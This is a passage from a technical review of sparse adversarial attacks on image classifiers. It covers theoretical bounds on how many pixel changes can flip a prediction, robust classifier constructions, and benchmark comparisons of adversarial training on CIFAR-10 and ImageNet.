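Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, avoid U_c by assuming instead that the classifier mislabels a share ε of all inputs. Their general theorem covers any space in which every set holding half the probability has nearly all other inputs close to it. The proof expands the error region twice. One round of changes can move more than half of all inputs into the error region, and another round can move nearly all inputs into that larger set.

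For a product distribution, in which all coordinates are independent, Talagrand's inequality covers both rounds at once. All but a share γ of the inputs lie within

√(n·ln(1/(εγ)))

changes of an input that the classifier gets wrong. With 3,072 features, an initial error of 1% and γ = 1%, this comes to 169 changes. Better accuracy helps little: with an initial error of one in a million, the figure is 238.

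The size of the box no longer affects the result, because the Hamming distance ignores how far each feature moves. If all inputs lie in a box that spans 72% of each feature's range, and a classifier has 1% error inside it, 99% of inputs are still within 169 changes of an error. The earlier figure of 1,766 also covered classifiers that make no errors inside the box.

The two theorems also define a successful attack differently. In the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, any change of label counts, even if the altered image belongs to the new class. Mahloujifar and colleagues require the classifier to be wrong about the altered input. For example, when an attacker turns over surplus heads, the majority really changes, so a classifier meant to report the majority makes no error.

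The same three researchers had already studied the uniform Boolean cube, in which every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An exact result is available there for the error region that is hardest to reach, which consists of the inputs closest to one particular input, such as the 1% of images with the fewest white pixels. With that region, 99% of inputs lie within about 129 changes of an error, compared with the general bound of 169.

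Photographs violate the assumption that pixels are independent. An image with independent pixels looks like television static, perhaps laid over a fixed average picture. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest studying whether the space of real images is concentrated, but they leave the question open.

### Finding the changes in reasonable time

A proof that the changes exist would worry a defender less if no attacker could find them. Finding the smallest sparse change is NP-hard in the worst case, which might seem to offer some protection. For product distributions it doesn't. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, gave an attack that runs in polynomial time. To raise the error from μ to ρ, it changes on average at most

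(2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1−ρ)))

coordinates. With 3,072 features and a target of 99%, the bound is 2,552 changes if the initial error is 10%, and more than 25,000, which is useless, if it is 1%.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this weakness with an algorithm that needs only a constant multiple of √(n·ln(1/(εδ))) changes, where δ is the share of inputs on which it may fail. This matches the existence proof up to a constant factor.

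The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates the chance that the input would land in the error region if all later coordinates were redrawn at random. If some value would multiply that chance by at least a set factor, the algorithm uses that value. It also replaces the existing value if keeping it would divide the chance by at least the same factor. Otherwise, it leaves the coordinate unchanged.

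The earlier attack compared differences instead of ratios, with a threshold of about 1/√n. When the initial chance is below that threshold, a single coordinate can reduce it to zero without triggering a change, whereas comparing ratios always triggers a change when the chance falls to zero. If the algorithm knew the chances exactly, it would always end in the error region, after at most √(2n·ln(1/ε)) changes on average. For n = 3,072 features and an initial error ε of 1%, the bound is about 168 changes. The practical version estimates the chances from samples and stops when they become too small to estimate.

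Etesami and colleagues also prove that a simpler search, which fixes all its queries in advance, needs exponentially many of them. In the coin example, random search near the starting point is so weak because turning over d coins at random shifts the number of heads by only about √d. A shift of √n therefore requires turning nearly all the coins at random, while an attacker who chooses which coins to turn needs only √n of them.

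This is consistent with the hardness proof, because the algorithm finds a change of about √n coordinates for most inputs, which is easier than finding the smallest change for every input. An attacker using it must also know which inputs the classifier gets wrong and be able to draw new inputs from the distribution. The paper that introduced the algorithm states that its attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

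### Enlarged digits

All these bounds contain n, which suggests that larger images are inherently easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replacing each pixel in MNIST digits with a b×b block of identical pixels, which enlarges the images without adding information.

The theorem concerns L2 distance. Suppose that, for every possible classifier of the original digits, a random image of some class has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with probability at least p. Then for every classifier of the enlarged digits, the same holds within distance bε. The converse also holds. To prove the first half, enlarge a small image and pass it to any large-image classifier. Together these steps form a classifier of small images, so by assumption a change of size at most ε fools it with probability at least p. Enlarging that change multiplies its L2 size by b, and the enlarged change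 fools the large-image classifier. For the converse, average each block of a large image and pass the result to a small-image classifier. An enlarged digit also has b times the L2 length of the original, so the best possible classifier is no less robust relative to the length of the image.

In the experiment, ordinary training did not achieve this, and the networks became far easier to attack as the digits grew. The experimenters had adapted only the fully connected layer to the new size, so each convolutional filter covered a smaller part of the digit. With adversarial training, the curves of error against attack size followed the theorem. The curve for 56×56 digits was twice as wide as the one for 28×28 digits, and the curve for 112×112 digits was twice as wide again.

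A second comparison kept the dimension nearly fixed. A 56×56 digit has 3,136 features, about as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to image complexity. They argue that photographs within a class vary more than digits do, so the photographs fill more of the cube and have a smaller U_c. This explanation fits their theorem, but they did not measure U_c for either dataset, and the curves describe particular networks, not the best possible ones.

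The paper remarks that an analogous result could be derived for other distances, including L0. For sparse changes, the number of pixels an attacker must change scales with the area of the block. When each pixel is enlarged into a b × b block, one changed pixel becomes b² changed pixels, so the best classifier of enlarged images can require at most b² times as many changes as the best classifier of small ones. For a lower bound, a classifier can replace each block with its median value, and an attacker then has to change at least half of the block's pixels to alter that value.

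Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image seven times in width and height brings it to the usual ImageNet size. This would increase the number of pixel changes needed to flip the best possible classifier by a factor of 25 to 49. The measured increase between the normally trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers was smaller, a factor of 7 to 12. ImageNet photographs are not simply enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, but the extra pixels alone do not make this smaller increase inevitable.

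### When a robust classifier exists

When the guarantee is empty, a robust classifier may still be possible. One is easy to build for the class in the 72% box if the second class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Images of the first class have no features above 0.72, while images of the second have about 860 on average, with a standard deviation of 25. A classifier that counts the features above 0.72 and sets its threshold at 430 still classifies every image of the first class correctly after any 429 changes. It does the same for all but about one in a thousand images of the second class after any 350 changes.

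Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a classifier can be robust to L2 changes only if the data from at least one class are concentrated in a small volume. They assume that the data lie in a ball of radius 1 and that no permitted change moves a point outside it. If some classifier has an error of at most δ under all changes of L2 size ε, then at least one class places a probability of at least 1 − δ on a set with a volume of at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class.

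Two classes could occupy the same small set, so a small volume alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists. The paper's second theorem therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Suppose each class has a set holding at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an error of at most δ + γ under changes of size ε.

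The paper illustrates this on a sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues have a similar impossibility theorem. The points in one class lie at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from a fixed point, and the other class covers the rest of the sphere. The first class's density is unbounded near the fixed point, so the impossibility theorem guarantees nothing in this case. A flat cut through the sphere separates the classes, and changes of size 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across it, however many dimensions the sphere has. Both theorems are correct, since one concerns spread-out classes and the other concerns concentrated, well-separated ones.

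The L2 proof does not carry over to sparse changes, because a sparse attacker can move any image to the edge of the cube by setting one feature to 1, which violates the assumption that changes stay inside the domain. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) uses Talagrand's inequality instead. It calls a class "localized" if a set of small volume holds most of its probability, and avoids the word "concentrated" to prevent confusion with concentration of measure. The two properties differ, since shrinking the box makes the class more localized but does not change the concentration bound under Hamming distance.

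Their first theorem assumes images in the unit cube and a classifier whose error is at most δ when an attacker may change any k features. At least one class then places a probability of at least 1 − δ on a set with a volume of at most

C·exp(−k²/n), where C = 1/(1 − V)

and V is the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, this holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ and the largest of the C values.

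Pal and colleagues point out that people recognise ImageNet photographs after a few pixels have changed, so ImageNet must be localized, though to an unknown degree. If a classifier withstands any change to 300 features, the number in 100 pixels, the theorem implies only that a class fits into about 55% of the cube, assuming C is close to 1. Classes of photographs almost certainly fit into a much smaller part of it, so Talagrand's inequality does not rule out a classifier that withstands 100 changed pixels.

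In their second theorem, they prove that separation is sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, as in the L2 case, under any measure of distance. For L0, the sets that hold most of each class must be more than 2k changes apart, except for a share γ. The box example satisfies this condition. Typical photographs of different classes differ in nearly every pixel, which suggests that real classes satisfy it too for small k. But the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to build the classifier, because its proof uses the sets themselves, and nobody has a description of the set of all dog photographs. Pal and colleagues approximate such sets with axis-aligned boxes in a classifier called Box-NN, and report better certified robustness than earlier methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

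### The best classifier for two Gaussian clouds

In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) chose a setting simple enough that they could find the best robust classifier. Two labels, +1 and −1, are equally likely. An input with label y is y·μ plus Gaussian noise, where μ is a fixed list of n numbers. The attacker sees the input and its label and may change any k features to any real numbers. In the main case the noise is independent across features, so each feature has a signal-to-noise ratio ν_i, its mean divided by its standard deviation. The squares of these ratios sum to 1, so the lowest possible error without an attack is 15.9%.

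Without an attack, the best classifier is linear. If the attacker can change even one feature (k = 1), every linear classifier fails completely, because one unbounded feature can outweigh all the others. Image features can't do this, since they stay between 0 and 1. The paper's alternative, FilTrun, first discards some features. It then multiplies each remaining feature by its weight, sorts the products, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. This removes extreme values that an attacker inserts.

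Write F for the features that FilTrun keeps, |ν_F| for the square root of the sum of their squared ratios, max ν_F for the largest ratio among them in absolute value, and Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. For any k below n/2, FilTrun's error under attack is at most

1/√(2 ln n) + Q(|ν_F| − 16k·√(2 ln n)·max ν_F / |ν_F|).

The matching lower bound comes from an attacker who erases information. When a feature points towards the true label, the attacker sometimes replaces it with a random value, just often enough to give the feature the same distribution under both labels. The attacker seldom has to replace a weak feature. Erasing a set of features A takes a budget of ln n times the sum of their absolute ratios. Every classifier then has an error of at least Q(|ν_rest|) − 1/ln n, where |ν_rest| is the same square root for the features outside A.

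If all features are equally informative, each ratio is 1/√n and the two bounds give a sharp threshold. As n grows, FilTrun neutralises any attack with a budget well below √(n/ln n), while at a budget of √n·ln n no classifier does better than guessing. When features differ in strength, the error can instead rise gradually with the budget. The best classifier stops using the strongest features first, because erasing them takes the least of the attacker's budget relative to the information lost.

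In one of the paper's examples, a single feature has a ratio of n^(−1/3) and the others have about n^(−1/2). A classifier that ignores the strong feature can neutralise attacks that change up to about n^(1/2) features, compared with only about n^(1/3) for one that keeps it. The linear classifier with ten heavy features had the same weakness, because an attacker needs the fewest changes when it targets the features with the most weight.

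These results are for very large n. With 3,072 equally informative features, the upper bound on FilTrun's error is already 81% at k = 1, too high to guarantee anything useful. The lower bound applies only from 445 changes, where the error is at least 37.5%. Talagrand's inequality gives a stronger limit. Any classifier must mislabel at least 15.9% of one of the two classes before any changes, so 141 changes are enough to make it mislabel 99% of that class, which raises the overall error to at least 49.5%.

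Delgosha and colleagues prove that their upper and lower bounds meet when the noise is independent. For correlated features, which are normal in images, they have upper and lower bounds but no proof that FilTrun is optimal. A follow-up, *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022), combines truncation with adversarial training. In the same model with independent noise, this method's error also approaches the optimum as n grows.

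## Could the number of classes, not the size of the image, set the limit?

The number of classes probably doesn't set the limit, at least for images whose pixels must keep valid values. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued that changing about m + 1 inputs is enough to move a ReLU network with m classes from any label to any other, however many inputs it has. For ten classes that means 11 inputs, whether the image has 784 or 3,072. The concentration bounds for those sizes are 65 and 128 even in the case that most favours the attacker, and they cover only untargeted attacks. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the class-based figure is no longer the smaller one, at 1,001 compared with a concentration bound of 894.

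### Reaching another cell with a few changes

The argument begins with a simpler kind of classifier, which divides the input space into cells with m hyperplanes (flat boundaries) and gives each cell a label. Each hyperplane has a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, that is positive on one side and negative on the other, so a list of m signs identifies a cell. Twenty hyperplanes can produce about a million cells. In this part of the argument, m is the number of hyperplanes, and the number of classes can be anything up to the number of cells.

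Write the m sums as Mx + b, where the matrix M has one row per hyperplane and one column per input. Suppose the attacker picks a direction d with at most k non-zero entries and moves the image from x to x + c·d. The sums become

Mx + b + c·Md.

The first two terms stay fixed as c grows, so the third eventually outweighs them and the sums take the signs of Md. If those signs match the target cell's, the attacker can reach the cell from any starting point by changing at most k inputs. Shamir and colleagues give the full proof. The match is sufficient but not necessary, because some of the sums may already have the right sign by a wide margin.

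The remaining question is whether any k columns of M combine to give the right signs. The paper assumes that the entries of M are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. With k = 1, the attacker needs one column that has the right pattern out of 2^m possible patterns, so n has to be about 2^m, or about a million inputs for 20 hyperplanes.

An attacker can do far better with two columns by also choosing their proportions. All the combinations of two columns form a plane, and each of the m sums changes sign exactly twice around a circle in that plane. The circle therefore passes through 2m sign patterns, which the paper also proves. There are about n²/2 pairs of columns, so if their patterns were independent, they would cover a large share of all 2^m patterns once n reached about √(2^m/m), which is 229 for m = 20.

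The paper supports that last step with experiments rather than a proof, because pairs that share a column don't give independent patterns. With m = 20 and n = 250, all the pairs of columns in a random matrix covered about 35% of the sign patterns, compared with about 70% if the patterns were independent. Moving away from a shared column, every pair must first flip one of the same 20 signs, so the 249 pairs that contain the column repeatedly produce the same few patterns that differ from the column's by one sign. Coverage rises quickly as n increases beyond 250, but at 250 the condition guarantees a two-input attack for only about a third of target cells.

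For general k, the combinations of k columns pass through roughly m^(k−1) sign patterns, and there are roughly n^k ways to choose the columns. If one again treats the choices as independent, k changes should suffice once n exceeds

2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k).

By this estimate, two changes to a CIFAR-10 image would be enough for up to about 28 hyperplanes. Shamir and colleagues describe the independence assumption as non-rigorous. The estimate also depends on the matrix being random, and a trained classifier's weights may not satisfy that assumption.

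### Following a path through the scores

The ReLU units of a deep network divide the input space into far too many pieces for this estimate to help. For networks, the paper uses a different argument, and this time m is the number of classes. It treats the network as a function that turns n inputs into m scores. The attacker starts with an image x, picks any image y that already has the desired label, and tries to give x exactly the same m scores as y by changing only m of x's inputs.

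As the input moves along a straight line from x to y, its scores trace a path from the scores of x to those of y. Every combination of scores on this path is possible, because some point on the line produces it. Suppose all but m inputs of x are now held fixed. Close to the current image the network is linear, so an m×m matrix describes how the m free inputs affect the m scores. Inverting this matrix gives the change in the free inputs that moves the scores a short way along the path.

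Suppose there are two classes and two free pixels. Raising the first pixel by 1 raises the first score by 2 and the second by 1, while raising the second pixel by 1 raises the first score by 1 and the second by 3. To lower the first score by 1 and raise the second by 1, the attacker solves 2a + b = −1 and a + 3b = 1, where a and b are the changes to the two pixels. The solution is to lower the first pixel by 0.8 and raise the second by 0.6. The attacker keeps changing the pixels in this direction until a ReLU unit switches on or off or the path bends, then computes a new matrix and continues.

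Reaching the end may take very many steps, but they all change the same m inputs, so the L0 distance never exceeds m. The classifier's output depends only on the final image. In L2 the steps add up, so a pixel that moves by 0.01 a thousand times in the same direction has moved by 10, which is ten times the range from black to white.

Shamir and colleagues left open whether some other argument could cover L2. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, found one for random-weight networks in which each layer is much smaller than the one before. For most such networks and any given input, a change whose L2 length is about 1/√n of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors, flips the output, and small gradient steps find it. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) relaxed the condition on layer sizes, and *Most Convolutional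 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addressed convolutional networks. None of these results depends on the number of classes.

### Why the count is m + 1 and not m

The method can get stuck if the matrix has no inverse. In a plain feedforward network, the matrix cannot have full rank wherever fewer than m units of some layer are active, and slightly adjusting the weights does not fix this. Shamir and colleagues reply that a random matrix of real numbers is singular with probability zero, and that a network has only finitely many linear pieces. This reply is inadequate because the network's matrices are not arbitrary.

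The attacker needs the extra input because of the second obstacle, which the paper calls reflection. When the attacker crosses a ReLU boundary, the matrix changes, and the direction that follows the path under the new matrix may lead back across the boundary, where the direction under the old matrix leads forward again. With exactly m free inputs, the attacker has only one direction to take on each side, and so can't get past the boundary.

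One more free input removes the deadlock. With m + 1 unknowns and m scores to match, some combination of input changes leaves every score unchanged. The attacker can add enough of that combination to stay on the far side of the boundary while the scores continue along the path.

Even then, the steps may keep getting shorter and converge before the end of the path, at a point the paper calls a sinkhole. Finitely many invertible matrices limit the length of the route through the input space, which rules out endless wandering but not sinkholes. The proposed remedy is to abandon a run that makes too little progress and try again with other random choices. The paper leaves open whether this always works, so m + 1 is a well-motivated but unproven estimate.

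### Eleven pixels on a handwritten digit

Shamir and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and a test accuracy of 95.72%. They let the method change only the 11 pixels, out of 784, whose values varied most across the training images. They then ran the randomised version 1,000 times, stopping any run that strayed from the path or took more than 2,000 steps.

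Many runs failed, but the successful ones turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits by changing only those 11 pixels. In the example that turned it into a 3, the score for 3 rose from 2.37 to 18.69, the score for 7 fell from 11.98 to 4.52, and all ten scores matched the target's to two decimal places. The algorithm found no solution when it could change only 10 pixels.

The match in the scores is strong evidence that the path-following works, at least on a small network. The failure at 10 pixels is weaker evidence for a limit. An algorithm with as many inputs as scores and no way around a reflection would be expected to fail there, even though some 10-pixel change might still alter the label.

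### A flip needs only a new top score

The method reproduces all m scores of the target image, while a targeted attack only needs to make the chosen class's score the highest. Even reproducing the target's exact probabilities requires matching only m − 1 numbers, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If pixel values have no limits, an attacker who only needs to control the label can usually do so with far fewer than m + 1 changes. Suppose the attacker moves a single input towards infinity. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so beyond some point every score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the highest rate eventually has the highest score, whatever the image showed. Each of the n inputs can go up or down, which gives 2n directions. If these directions were split evenly among 1,000 classes, about 300 of the 301,056 directions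 in an ImageNet image would lead to any given class. Real networks may favour a few classes at extreme values, and then changing one input could not produce some target labels. But where a suitable direction exists, one change is enough, and the number of classes affects only how hard that direction is to find.

### Keeping the pixels in range

No image file can hold such a pixel. Shamir and colleagues say that their analysis lets values run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it doesn't apply directly to images. They suggest that an attacker might make up for a limited range by changing more inputs, but they don't say how many more.

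This was Daniely and Schacham's main criticism of the approach, which they illustrated with a linear classifier. Each input lies between −1 and 1, no weight is larger than 1/√n, and the score is at least 1. To bring the score down to zero, the changes must add up to at least √n, so an attacker who changes only a few inputs has to push at least one of them far outside the range. With 3,072 inputs, the changes must total at least about 55. Changing only eleven inputs would mean moving them by 5 on average, but an input can move by at most 2 without leaving the range, so the attacker must change at least 28. With ImageNet's 150,528 features, the minimum is 194. So the size of the image can matter again when values are limited, and in this example the minimum grows with the same square root as in the concentration bounds.

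Measured counts of changed pixels for targeted attacks have been available since Carlini and Wagner published their L0 attack, which keeps every pixel value within the valid range. For each image, they recorded the count for an easy, an average and a hard target class.

| Dataset | m + 1 | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
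| ImageNet | 1,001 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

(The counts are averages over images. For ImageNet, the first is for an untargeted attack and the last is for the class that the network considers least likely.)

The table is consistent with the class-count idea but doesn't establish it. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, and their counts are similar even though a CIFAR-10 image has four times as many features. The counts for ImageNet, which has more classes, are much higher. But ImageNet images also have more pixels, and an attack from 2016 gives only a loose upper limit.

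A newer attack brings the ImageNet figure well below 1,001. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) attacked two normally trained ImageNet networks, a VGG and a ResNet-50, with a randomly chosen target class for each image and all values kept in range. Changing 150 pixels produced the target label for 98.2% of images on the VGG and 95.6% on the ResNet. When attacks could change only 150 single features, the best succeeded for 92.8% of images on the VGG and 94.2% on the ResNet. Those 150 features are less than a sixth of m + 1, even though the m + 1 argument doesn't require values to stay in range.

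Their results also show how many more pixels an attacker has to change to reach a particular class. Untargeted attacks on the same networks succeeded about as often with 50 pixels (97.6% and 94.6%) as targeted attacks did with 150. The targeted attacks had ten times as many tries, so with equal tries the difference may be somewhat more than threefold. Having 999 wrong labels to choose from clearly helps an attacker, but forcing a particular one takes far fewer than one pixel change per class.

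### Do more classes make a network harder to attack?

Theory and experiment both suggest that networks with more classes are easier to attack when the attacker accepts any wrong label. If m + 1 were the limit, they would be harder to attack. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives a bound under which adversarial changes become easier to find as the number of equally common classes grows. In the experiments of *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), networks trained on more of the classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) were generally less robust, though the trend was noisy.

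*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) kept the images the same but merged some labels into a single class called "other". Reducing the ten labels to six barely improved robustness, but reducing them to four or two made the networks much more robust. The theory and the label-merging experiment concern dense attacks, so they don't test the sparse argument directly. But they suggest that a count that rises with m is the wrong way to predict untargeted flips.

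### Adversarial training and median filters

Shamir and colleagues concluded that adversarial training "should have no effect on the existence of adversarial examples", because it changes neither the number of classes nor the piecewise linear form of the network. The limit on pixel values matters here too. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports robust accuracies of 34.8% and 58.0% for two CIFAR-10 networks trained on sparse attacks, when the attack could change 20 pixels, or up to 60 features, to any valid colour. By their argument, changing 11 features should have been enough to produce any label. Both figures are upper limits, and 11 features might still be enough with values far outside the valid range, but no attacker could put such values in an image.

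According to the paper, two defences should escape its conclusion. One adds random noise to the input, which hides the exact starting point. The other is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A median is continuous and piecewise linear, since it can be calculated using only maximum and minimum operations, but the paper exempts median filters because it says they are usually not continuous. The median filter therefore falls within the scope of the argument and is a counterexample to it.

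A two-class network could classify images by whether the median of their 3,072 features is above 0.5. If 60% of an image's features are above 0.5, the attacker has to change about 300 of them to flip the label, however extreme the new values are. The path-following method fails on this network because the median depends on only one or two features at a time, so the few that the attacker is free to change usually don't affect the scores. A piecewise linear network with few classes is therefore not guaranteed to have a sparse attack, even if the new values are unlimited.

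Adi Shamir later took a different view of adversarial training in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021). He and his coauthors consider two-class networks with inputs between 0 and 1, and measure changes in L2. They propose that natural images lie on or near a thin surface in the input space, and that training pulls the decision boundary close to that surface, with shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples and pushes the boundary further from the images, so an attacker has to make a larger change, but adversarial examples still exist.

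## How much does training against dense attacks help against sparse ones?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against dense attacks forces a sparse attacker to change roughly three to four times as many pixels for the same effect. The classifier remains very fragile, since changing 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels is still enough to change its prediction on nearly every image.

### Twenty pixels on CIFAR-10

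*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran its attack, GRS, on nine classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Five were trained against attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255, and four against attacks with an L2 limit of 0.5. Each of the five L∞-trained classifiers keeps a robust accuracy above 50% under the dense attacks it was trained against, but they kept only 3.1% to 8.5% when GRS could change 20 pixels. The L2-trained classifiers did slightly better, at 6.4% to 11.8%. Two other classifiers, sAT and sTRADES, were trained against sparse attacks and kept 34.8% and 58.0%.

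The table covers the convolutional networks. The remaining L∞-trained classifier, a transformer called XCiT, had the 8.5%.

| Trained against | Network | Accuracy before the attack | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels | Correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | PreAct ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 4.6% | 5% |
| L∞ | ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 5.0% | 6% |
| L∞ | WideResNet-28-10, model A | 92.2% | 3.4% | 4% |
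| L∞ | WideResNet-28-10, model B | 92.4% | 3.1% | 3% |
| L2 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 90.6% | 7.9% | 9% |
| L2 | ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 6.4% | 7% |
| L2 | WideResNet-28-10, model C | 95.2% | 7.5% | 8% |
| L2 | WideResNet-28-10, model D | 91.8% | 11.8% | 13% |
| Sparse (sAT) | PreAct ResNet-18 | 84.5% | 34.8% | 41% |
| Sparse (sTRADES) | PreAct ResNet-18 | 89.8% | 58.0% | 65% |

A classifier that makes more mistakes before the attack has fewer correct answers to lose, and the last column corrects for this. The correction is approximate because the accuracies before the attack come from *Sparse-PGD* and cover the whole test set, while GRS attacked 1,000 or 2,000 images. It changes little on CIFAR-10. The two most accurate L∞-trained networks are also the least resistant to sparse changes.

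### The gain depends on the budget

Twenty pixels is a harsh test, and the protection looks much better at smaller budgets. The next table follows one classifier of each kind.

| Pixels changed | Normally trained | L∞-trained | L2-trained | sAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22.5% | 32.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | at most 0.1% | 9.5% | 14.3% | 45.9% |
| 20 | at most 0.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 34.8% |
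| 30 | at most 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 19.7% |

(For the three adversarially trained classifiers, all rows except the one for 20 pixels come from a simpler variant of GRS and 1,000 images.)

L∞ training appears to give substantial protection at five changed pixels and negligible protection at 20, so it is more informative to compare pixel counts that have the same effect. Changing three pixels reduces the normally trained classifier's accuracy to 21.8%, and the L∞-trained one falls to about the same level at ten. Five pixels for the normally trained classifier correspond to between 15 and 20 for the L∞-trained one, and eight correspond to slightly fewer than 30. The L∞-trained classifier therefore withstands between three and four times as many changed pixels. The factor is about four for the L2-trained classifier and nearly ten for sAT.

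The first test of this kind gave a smaller factor. In 2018, Modas and his coauthors ran SparseFool on a ResNet-18 that they had trained against dense attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports that the attack still succeeded on every image, and that the share of pixels it changed rose only from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from about 13 pixels to 25. The success rate is not very informative, since SparseFool can keep changing pixels until the label flips. The pixel counts are more useful, but their ratio is only a rough measure of how much the training helped, because SparseFool often changes many more pixels than necessary. In 2019, Croce and Hein similarly found that L2 training partly reduced the success of sparse attacks, while L∞ training helped only when the attacker also had to keep each pixel close to its original colour.

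Training against attacks with a limited L1 distance carries over to sparse attacks better than either. *Sparse-PGD* tested two such classifiers, trained with an L1 limit of 12, alongside the convolutional networks from RobustBench. The table gives their robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack.

| Trained against | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (four classifiers) | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
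| L2 (four classifiers) | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| L1 (two classifiers) | 43.2–45.9% | 28.0–29.0% | 16.8–16.9% |

The L1-trained classifiers are the most accurate under attack, even though they have the lowest accuracies before it, 80.7% and 76.2%. The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. With ten changed pixels, the normally trained classifier keeps an accuracy of 0.1%, four L∞-trained ones keep 6.1% to 11.6%, and two L1-trained ones keep 17.3% and 18.5%.

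### On ImageNet, the benefit is hard to see at 20 pixels

The same comparison on ImageNet at first suggests that L∞ training achieves almost nothing for convolutional networks:

| Classifier | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normally trained | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, L∞-trained | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained, model E | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
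| ResNet-50, L∞-trained, model F | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT transformer, L∞-trained | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

With 20 changed pixels, one L∞-trained ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate than the normally trained one, and the other is level with it. But L∞-trained classifiers usually make considerably more mistakes on ImageNet before any attack, which hides part of their resistance. Dividing each classifier's robust accuracy at 100 pixels by its robust accuracy at 20 removes most of this distortion, because both numbers exclude the images it got wrong before the attack. The ratio is 5% for the normally trained ResNet-50 and 15% and 20% for the two L∞-trained ones, so their accuracy falls more slowly as the number of changed pixels grows. At 100 pixels they are about as accurate as the normally trained network is at 50, which suggests that attacks in this range need about twice as many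 pixels to be equally effective against them.

XCiT is far more robust than the other four. This may be due to its design, its training or both. GRS's tests did not include a normally trained XCiT, so they can't separate the two. On CIFAR-10 an XCiT was also the best of the L∞-trained classifiers, but only by a few percentage points.

### Do successful attacks spread out after adversarial training?

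Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (February 2026) conclude in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks, which seems to contradict the results above. They studied distances between L1 and L2. Such a distance is calculated by raising the size of each change to a power p between 1 and 2, adding up the results and taking the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the L1 distance, and p = 2 gives L2.

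They trained nine networks on four datasets, once normally and once adversarially. In adversarial training, three quarters of each batch were attacked images, each with a randomly chosen p between 1 and 2. For every network and every p, they set the attack size so that accuracy fell to a third of its original value, then measured how concentrated the successful changes were. After adversarial training, attacks with p at or near 1 generally changed a larger share of the pixels, and on transformers they changed almost the whole image.

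None of the attacks used for these measurements was designed to change as few pixels as possible. An L1 limit doesn't restrict the number of pixels changed, so an attack may also make small changes wherever they help. The measurements can therefore be misleading, as changing 2% of the pixels reduces the accuracy of the two L1-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to about 17%. Duhme and colleagues also found evidence that the pixel count depends on the attack. They ran one algorithm at p = 1 and another at p = 1.01, which is almost the same distance, and the first changed noticeably more pixels on most networks. By their concentration measures, the sparsest changes for adversarially trained networks came at a p of about 1.3, not 1.

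The way the attack's size is set also favours the paper's conclusion. A more robust network needs a larger attack before its accuracy falls to a third, and a large L1 total has to be spread over many pixels. Each feature can change by at most 1, so an attack with an L1 total of 100 must change at least 100 features, or at least 34 colour pixels. Some of the spreading therefore comes from the larger total.

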